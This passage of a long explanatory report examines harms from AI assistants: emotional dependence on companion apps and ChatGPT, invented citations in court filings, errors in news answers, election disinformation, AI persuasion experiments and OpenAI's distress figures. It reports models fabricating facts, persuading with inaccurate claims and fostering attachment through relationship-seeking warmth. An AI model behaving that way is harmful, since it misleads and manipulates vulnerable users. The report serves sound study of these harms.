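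The instructions partly explain this, since one of the five suggested activities was trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the assistant. The researchers had also recruited lonelier people, hoping to see a larger effect. Even so, neither group reported a measurable rise in dependence.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, 2026) surveyed 114 of the same people a year later. Those who had been more motivated to use AI in 2024, for any reason, tended to report more problematic use in 2025. What they used it for explained more of this link than how often they used it. Even people who had wanted AI mainly for practical purposes were at higher risk if they used it in 2025 to manage their feelings.

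This supports the idea that people can go from using AI for tasks to depending on it, but less strongly than it seems. The researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so some of these people may have had the problem from the start. The scale also counts turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will score higher almost by definition.

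Kirk and colleagues ran a stronger test by varying how warm the AI was. They made versions of Meta's Llama model whose manner ranged from cold and formal to eager for a relationship, using a steering vector, which is a pattern added to a model's internal activity to turn a trait up or down. About 2,000 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

On scales of 0 to 100, people with the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt about 10 points better understood. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future. But their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who had talked to the cold versions. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more became sadder each week to stop while liking the AI less and less. This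 could be an early sign of dependence, though mild sadness at saying goodbye over a month is much less serious than addiction.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. A company that uses RLHF with ratings of short conversations would therefore overestimate how much people want warmth in the long run. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored somewhat below the level at which attachment peaked.

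### How companion apps differ

A companion app starts where an assistant's user may arrive after months. The main differences look like this:

| | ChatGPT and similar assistants | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Questions and tasks | A friend or partner | Role play and conversation |
| Persona | One default manner, which users can adjust | One named companion that the user customises | A huge choice of characters, many made by users |
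| Memory | Little in 2022, much more by 2025 | Keeps facts about the user as part of the relationship | Patchy over long chats |
| Session length | Usually short, but hours for a few people | Frequent chats over months or years | Often long, with a reported average of over an hour a day |
| Age of users | Teenagers and adults | Officially adults | Mostly young; open-ended chat for adults only since late 2025 |

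Persona and purpose probably matter most. A user who opens Replika has already decided to look for company, and the app answers in character from the first message. Memory may matter less than people assume. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants an AI that remembered earlier chats and others one that couldn't. Participants easily noticed the difference, but it had little effect on most outcomes. A month may be too short to test this, since a shared history presumably becomes more valuable over years.

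An assistant can be less risky for each user than a companion app and still make more people dependent, because it has more users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 of an assistant's 500 million users becomes dependent, and 1 in 50 of a companion app's 10 million users does. The app is 20 times as risky for each user, but the assistant has 500,000 dependent users and the app has 200,000. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, which is close to the 0.1% assumed here for the assistant.

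### When Replika changed

In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. That month, Luka removed erotic role play from the app in Italy and elsewhere. Users wrote that their companions had turned cold overnight or seemed like someone else. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

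Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard later studied the episode and found that users who felt their companion had lost its identity were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. This reaction was about more than sex. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes earlier research by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, who found that Replika users felt intense loss when company policies or technical changes altered or ended the relationship.

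The argument for early release depends on being able to fix problems later, but a fix can itself hurt users who have become attached. Luka had reason to worry about sexual content, particularly for minors, but by the time it acted, some adults had built part of their lives around the feature. A slower change, with warning, might have hurt them less.

Other research on companion apps finds comfort as well as harm. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody can check what those students would have done without it, but it would be strange to dismiss their accounts while accepting accounts of harm.

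Researchers at Aalto University compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of other groups and interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often described turning to a companion when they were grieving or lonely. According to the university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Replika users' posts focused increasingly on their relationships but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The same person could feel better during a conversation but worse over the year.

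### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested at once, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again.

The resemblance to Replika is striking because OpenAI had built ChatGPT for general use, although Altman did mark GPT-4o's launch by posting the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. People had made a companion out of an assistant, and they grieved over a routine software update. Describing a product as a tool therefore doesn't prevent people from treating it as a companion. By then OpenAI had Replika as a precedent, and its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o had named emotional reliance as a risk.

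The protests don't show how many people were attached, though. A few thousand committed people can fill a forum, and the most isolated may not post at all. Some protesters also had reasonable product complaints unrelated to dependence, such as missing GPT-4o's prose style or having built their work around it.

Before retiring GPT-4o for good, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be several hundred thousand people, but the figure is a poor measure of how many were attached to the model. It includes people who liked GPT-4o for writing fiction, and leaves out anyone who was attached to it but couldn't pay for a subscription.

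### Do lonely people simply seek out chatbots?

If lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier than everyone else even if the chatbots have no effect on them. This clearly explains part of the difference, but it is uncertain whether it explains all of it.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) examined whether loneliness predicts later social use of chatbots, or the reverse. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. But people whose social use of chatbots increased also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

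Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later emotional isolation when they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use didn't predict further disconnection. Feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use on both measures. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) adds that the researchers also asked about events such as break-ups and moving house, and none of these predicted a later rise in chatbot use. This makes it less likely that a major life event caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use, though something else that makes people lonely could have.

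*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those with more intense use at the follow-up spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. These results are consistent with chatbots crowding out friends.

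The link is small. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and an equal increase in time in person went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a wellbeing loss of about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced time in person, which hardly anyone would notice. The same follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing, so people may have turned to Character.AI because they were already seeing less of their friends. But averages can hide larger effects in some groups. An earlier Stanford study, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), found lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions.

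Randomised trials, which avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to use a chatbot, have found little harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

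Trials haven't found much lasting benefit either. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a trial Dunn helped run in which students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to another student chosen at random, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to a student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Chatbot use may therefore leave people lonelier than they would otherwise be if it replaces time with other people, even when the chatbot does no direct harm.

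Selection probably explains much of the gap between heavy users and everyone else. It can't explain the shift in preferences in the MIT and OpenAI trial, or the attachment that Kirk and colleagues produced by making a model warmer, because both studies assigned conversations at random. Chatbots can therefore make people want more of them. It is much less certain that they also make people lonelier. The trials lasted about a month, with a few minutes of use a day, while the most attached users talk for hours over many months. Dunn thinks we still don't know whether chatbots help severely lonely people or isolate them further.

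## How much damage did false and misleading answers do?

Only a minority of users grow attached to an assistant, but anyone who asks one a question may get a false answer. Most false answers are accidents, such as when a model makes up a court case or names the wrong pope. People can also use an assistant to deceive others, for instance by having it write propaganda or argue for a candidate. Developers can reduce the accidents by making models more accurate, but a more capable model may also write more persuasive propaganda.

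### Why models make things up

Researchers call an invented fact a hallucination. Next-word prediction works well for text with a regular form, such as an American legal citation, which consists of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page and a year. A model can therefore easily write a citation that looks perfect. But it can't work out from patterns whether the case exists. It has to have learned that from its training data, and if it hasn't, the most plausible citation it can produce is an invented one.

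Scoring makes the problem worse. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that training and testing reward guessing when a model is unsure. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it says it doesn't know. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a three-point penalty. Human feedback can work like the test without a penalty if raters prefer a confident answer and don't check it.

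### Invented cases in court

The best-known example comes from airline passenger Roberto Mata's lawsuit over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did his research with ChatGPT and relied on six court opinions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that the lawyers stood by their research until the judge threatened sanctions.

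In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. He also ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but he said they had to check what they filed. He dismissed Mata's suit the same day because it came too late, so the fake cases probably did the client little harm.

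Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but it didn't. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

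Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, analysed the database in October, when it had 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most entries don't identify the tool. ChatGPT is the most common in those that do, but products sold specifically to lawyers also appear. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal tools that look up real documents before answering.

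These counts include only cases that courts noticed, so they don't give a failure rate. Nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations got through. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, which seems fair given how many documents courts receive. His quarterly count also fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the last quarter by 23 November. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline. Some of the decline may not be real, since recent decisions can take time to reach the database and subtler mistakes are harder to catch. A judge can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but may not notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. Hicks (2026) warns in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* of AI arguments that quietly hurt the client.

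### Who is liable for a false answer?

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could book a flight and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. When Moffatt sought the difference, Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation* reports that the Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

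*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* doesn't count as harm from an RLHF assistant, though people often cite it as an early failure of generative AI. According to Hong and Foster, the chatbot conversation took place on 11 November 2022, which was 19 days before ChatGPT came out. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and it may well have been a scripted bot. The ruling is still useful because its legal reasoning would apply equally to a company that put a modern assistant on its website.

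The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) adds that Walters, as a public figure, couldn't show "actual malice", meaning knowledge that a statement is false or reckless disregard for whether it is.

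OpenAI had an unusually easy case because the journalist admitted that he hadn't believed the summary, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes. The ruling offers little guidance on cases where a private person's employer believes a false answer. In March 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained to his country's data-protection authority that ChatGPT had described him as the murderer of two of his sons. He had never been accused of such a crime, but the answer contained correct details about his home town and family. He found the answer only because he asked ChatGPT about himself, and he couldn't find out who else had seen something similar.

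### Errors in news answers

False answers embarrassed Google as early as its first demonstration of Bard in February 2023, but nobody counted them on a large scale until later. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the biggest audit. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorial comment added by the assistant. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

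| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% includes answers with correct facts and a bad link, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Twenty percent of answers had significant problems with accuracy, and all four assistants scored about the same on this measure. Some mistakes were very basic. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Of the answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, including quotations that did not appear in any source.

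Even the 20% figure has limitations. The broadcasters that graded the answers compete with assistants for audiences, and they were judging how well the assistants used the broadcasters' own reporting. The questions included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Ordinary users rarely give such an instruction, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The study also didn't test human journalists or a search engine on the same questions. The questions varied in difficulty too. Among answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, 48% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

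The BBC had run a smaller version six months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237), too large a drop to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, and ChatGPT didn't improve on accuracy. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate progress.

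Assistants had also become less likely to decline questions. They refused 3% of questions in the BBC's first round and 0.5% in the larger study. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, found a bigger change in its own tests of false claims in the news. Chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never a year later, while their rate of false information nearly doubled. Developers who added web search to their assistants to make them more current had, in effect, also made them less likely to respond that they didn't know.

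Propagandists can also reach users through chatbots' web searches. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found chatbots passing on material from Russian outlets under sanctions. These outlets intend to persuade, though neither the user nor the assistant's developer does.

### Did assistants disrupt the 2024 elections?

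About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt those elections. Altman told senators in May 2023 that one of his greatest concerns was that models could persuade people through one-to-one, interactive disinformation, with an American election due the following year. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation, including the AI-generated kind, as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

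Investigators found little damage from AI disinformation in the 2024 elections. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and found no sign that they had changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations around the world that tried to use its models, and that none of the election-related ones had built a lasting audience. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes and judged that half weren't meant to deceive. They thought most of the others would have been cheap to make without AI.

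Meta and OpenAI had an interest in finding little harm, but the Turing Institute and the Princeton researchers had no such interest and reached similar conclusions. The forecasts of chaos were wrong, at least for 2024. Nobody has ruled out the specific harm Altman feared, because researchers who count viral posts can't see private conversations, and most of the content they counted was images, audio and video made by other kinds of AI.

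One of the clearer election failures of 2024 was an accident. After President Biden withdrew in July, Grok, the assistant on the social network X, wrongly told users that the deadline for getting a new candidate on the ballot had passed in nine states. Election officials from five states complained that the answer had reached millions of people and that X took more than a week to correct it. X later had Grok direct people with election questions to an official voting website. The error doesn't appear to have kept anyone from voting, since the deadlines applied to parties rather than voters.

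### How persuasive are they?

The elections didn't show what assistants could do if someone used them to persuade people on a large scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models. The researchers told the models to argue for one side and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

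The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and a month later 36% to 42% of their effect remained. Giving the models personal information about the participant, which many people had worried about, added less than half a point. Telling the models to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better.

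Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 factual claims, mostly with a language model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of older (August 2024) | up 3.5 points | down 12.5 points |
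| Llama models with a reward model that picks the most persuasive reply | up 2.3 points | down 2.2 points |
| Llama models trained to imitate successful conversations | no clear change | up 4.9 points |

The reward model here works like the one in RLHF, but it predicts changes of opinion instead of approval. Using it, the researchers made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so restrictions on the largest models wouldn't stop a determined propagandist. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is in one way more worrying, because the researchers didn't train either version to persuade, yet OpenAI's ordinary updates had made the newer one more persuasive and less accurate at this task.

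In the most persuasive set-up, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. But the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. More likely, a model asked for a lot of facts runs out of good ones.

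Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before real elections and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were closer to 10 points.

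These are large effects by the standards of political advertising, but campaigns can't easily reproduce them. The participants were paid, and few voters would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about housing policy with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their results. This limit would matter less if the persuasion came from an assistant that people already used every day for other things.

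### Using the same ability to correct false beliefs

The same ability can serve a better purpose. In a 2024 experiment with 2,190 Americans, GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth. Each participant described a theory they believed and their reasons for it, so the model could answer those particular reasons, which a general leaflet can't do. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

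Later experiments by the same group and their collaborators replicated the result. It held when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, and it disappeared when the researchers stopped the model from using facts and evidence. So there is good reason to think that accurate arguments produced the result, rather than special trust in machines.

But assistants can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In a study released in early 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against conspiracy theories that about 2,700 Americans were unsure of. GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. A second, corrective conversation undid the new beliefs, and instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for a conspiracy. Both remedies require someone to apply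 them, and a person misled by an assistant won't usually know to ask for a correction.

### Who paid, and could they get it back?

Most of the documented losses were financial and fairly small. Moffatt got the money back. In the cases involving American lawyers that Vaquill analysed, the median payment was $3,000, though the largest was about $110,000. Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that lawyers who file fake citations can still win if they were right on the merits. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on cases that didn't exist, and an appeals court set it aside in 2025. Courts are good at reversing this kind of error because an opponent has a reason to look for it.

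These mistakes can also harm people who didn't make them. Opponents pay lawyers to search for cases that don't exist, and other litigants wait while judges deal with the false citations. One federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false AI citations, and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A client whose case ends this way may not get another chance. The stakes can be higher in criminal cases. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing that contained invented police testimony.

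Developers bore almost none of this damage. Judge Castel fined the lawyers, the Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay, and OpenAI won the case Walters brought against it. There were good reasons for each decision, since lawyers have a duty to check citations and OpenAI had warned its users. But developers learned from these failures while other people bore the losses, which gives developers less reason to fix such problems quickly.

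A false accusation is harder to reverse than a wrong answer about a refund, because the victim may never learn who read it. False medical advice can be worse, as in the case of the man with bromide poisoning, and no court can fully undo that harm. On the evidence so far, though, the harm from most accidental falsehoods about law, travel and news was reversible for people who discovered them in time.

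### Can anyone measure slow damage to shared knowledge?

Many small errors might still add up to serious harm, such as a public that believes more falsehoods or no longer knows whom to trust. The usual evidence for this is weak, because trust in news was already falling before many people could have used ChatGPT for news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, trust in news had fallen to 37%, its lowest level since 2015, while 10% of people used chatbots for news. In earlier editions of the survey, trust had fallen from 44% in 2021 to 40% in early 2023.

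A real effect would also be hard to see in a survey like this. If assistants' errors lowered trust by 5 percentage points among the 10% who use them for news, overall trust would fall by half a point, which is well within the survey's normal movement from year to year.

Researchers can measure some of the steps that would lead to damage. In BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and 42% said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People are therefore unlikely to catch many errors, and some will blame a newspaper for an assistant's mistake. These findings don't show how many false beliefs people end up with,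 or whether they would have fewer if they relied on social media instead.

A randomised experiment could measure the damage better. In 2018 economists paid a random group of Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, and found that they knew less about the news afterwards but held less polarised views on policy. Researchers could similarly ask one random group to use assistants for news and another to avoid them, then test what each group knew. This would miss damage that reaches both groups. The *Financial Times* has said that its traffic from search fell by 25% to 30% as search engines began to answer questions directly. If newspapers lose so many readers that they cut their reporting, people who never use an assistant will know less too.

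## How many people were harmed, and how many were helped?

Lawsuits and case reports describe individual people. The broadest figures on psychological distress among ChatGPT's users are the percentages in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used that number to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

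| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows add up to nearly 3 million people, but the true total is lower because some users show more than one kind of sign. The weekly figures can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, because a person who talks about suicide every week appears in every week's count. Over a year, the number of people who talk about suicide could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 62 million.

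To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, asked clinicians to review them, and used a detection system to flag real conversations that matched. When the signs are this rare, even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400,000 of the 800 million users are planning suicide in a given week, and that the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag 360,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake. The total, about 1.16 million, would be close to OpenAI's figure but about three times the true number.

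OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially, but it doesn't say how far it corrected for false alarms. The 0.15% also misses people who hint at suicide or never mention it to ChatGPT, because it covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

Most importantly, the first two rows count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. A woman who was suicidal before she opened ChatGPT and called her sister because of its reply would be counted in the 1.2 million. The attachment row is closer to a measure of harm because it is meant to capture emotional reliance, but the company says only that these users show potential signs of reliance.

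### Are these rates unusual?

Much more distress among ChatGPT's users than in the general population would be a reason for suspicion, but the two are hard to compare. In England, 6.7% of people aged 16 to 74 reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, according to *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm* (Butt, Randall and colleagues). In South Korea, 7.7% of the general population reported them in the past two weeks, according to *The prevalence of suicidal ideation and depression among primary care patients*. Both figures are far above the 0.15% for ChatGPT, but both surveys measured thoughts, and the English question explicitly included people who would never act on them.

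American data use a definition closer to OpenAI's. MindSite News' *Suicidal Thinking Is Falling Among Teens And Youth, New Federal Report Shows* (2025) reports that 1.8% of US adults made a suicide plan in the year before a 2024 survey. Comparing this with a weekly figure requires a guess about how long planning lasts. If each of these people planned in only one week of the year, about 0.035% of adults would be planning in an average week. If each planned in four weeks, it would be about 0.14%, almost the same as OpenAI's figure.

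OpenAI's rate is about what a random group of American adults would produce if planning usually took up a month of the year and everyone told ChatGPT about it. Many people surely don't tell it, which could mean that ChatGPT's users are more distressed than average, that planning lasts longer, or that the detector flags too many people. Its users also include teenagers and people all over the world. The data are too imprecise to show whether planning is more common among ChatGPT's users than among American adults.

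National trends in suicidal thoughts and plans don't settle the question either, because the pandemic and much else could also have affected them. SAMHSA (2025), the US government's mental-health agency, reports that the share of American teenagers with serious suicidal thoughts fell from 12.9% in 2021 to 10.1% in 2024, as chatbots were spreading. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* notes a slight rise in 2025. Among adults, the share making a suicide plan rose from 1.4% to 1.8% between 2021 and 2024.

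Hannah Jongsma and colleagues pooled international studies in 2019 and found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 4,100 a week among 800 million people. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is much larger, but it also includes people who have been ill for years, people with mania, and false alarms. Between 1.5% and 3.5% of people have a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives, so signs of one in 0.07% of users would not be surprising even if ChatGPT had no effect.

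### A rough count of "AI psychosis"

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to count cases of psychosis in which a chatbot seems to have been involved. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he asked his readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, without telling them the subject in advance. The 4,156 who answered reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 close contacts, which gives 77 cases among 623,400 people, or about 1 in 8,000. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year.

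The method is crude, but he tested it by also asking how many of these contacts were identical twins or named Michael, and the answers were close to the known rates.

Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify as some form of AI psychosis:

- 19 people already had a psychotic illness.
- 19 had major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- 16 had picked up strange ideas but were otherwise fairly normal.
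- 6 had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic.

Under the strict definition, which counts only the last group, the rate is about 1 in 100,000 a year. Among 800 million users, that would be about 8,000 cases a year, compared with 80,000 under the loose definition.

Even the strict figure may mostly reflect coincidence. At Jongsma's rate, about 166 of the 623,400 contacts would develop a psychotic disorder each year, with or without chatbots. If just a few percent of them happened to be using a chatbot heavily at the time, that alone would produce six cases. But the strict definition also excludes everyone who was already ill, and a chatbot may have made some of them much worse. Alexander offers the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate for lack of anything better, which seems about right.

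*The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, from JMIR Publications, reports that a third of the mental-health professionals who responded had encountered AI psychosis. The survey received only 97 responses, though, and members of a digital psychiatry society are presumably more likely than most clinicians to look for it.

### Altman's 1,500 a week

In September 2025, Altman told Tucker Carlson in an interview that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide and about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT. From those figures, he estimated that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still kill themselves, "assuming this is right", according to The Singju Post. He added that they had probably talked to it about suicide.

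This estimate comes from multiplication, not from ChatGPT's records of conversations. The inputs are reasonable. Fortune (2025) cites the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, which is nearly 14,000 a week, and 800 million people are about a tenth of humanity. But the estimate assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and they may well differ in age, income and country. The claim that they discussed suicide with ChatGPT is a guess, since some of the 1,500 may have used it only for unrelated tasks such as spreadsheets.

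Altman was talking about missed chances to help, and the figure of about 1,500 is reasonable as an expression of worry. But the calculation gives the same result no matter what ChatGPT says to anyone.

### How many deaths could bad replies cause?

If 1% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly figure receive a bad reply, and 1 in 10,000 of those people die as a result, there are 12,000 bad replies and 1.2 deaths a week, or about 62 deaths a year. Nobody has measured either rate, so the calculation shows only how the number of deaths depends on them. The table shows deaths a year for different values of the two rates.

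| Assumed share who get a bad reply | 1 in 100,000 of them die | 1 in 10,000 die | 1 in 1,000 die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 6 | 62 |
| 1% | 6 | 62 | 624 |
| 10% | 62 | 624 | 6,240 |

The highest result is 10,000 times the lowest, and even the extremes are not easy to rule out. In OpenAI's own tests, its updated model fell short in 9% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose conversations that models tend to fail on, so the share in ordinary use should be lower. The share also depends on who judges the replies. Clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

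The chance of death is even harder to estimate. Suppose Altman's figure is right and all 1,500 people were among that week's 1.2 million. The average risk of dying that week among the 1.2 million would then be 1 in 800. A bad reply that added 1 in 10,000 to that risk would raise it by 8%, and one that added 1 in 1,000 would raise it by 80%. An 80% increase seems large for a single reply, but perhaps not for months of bad replies, which several of the lawsuits allege.

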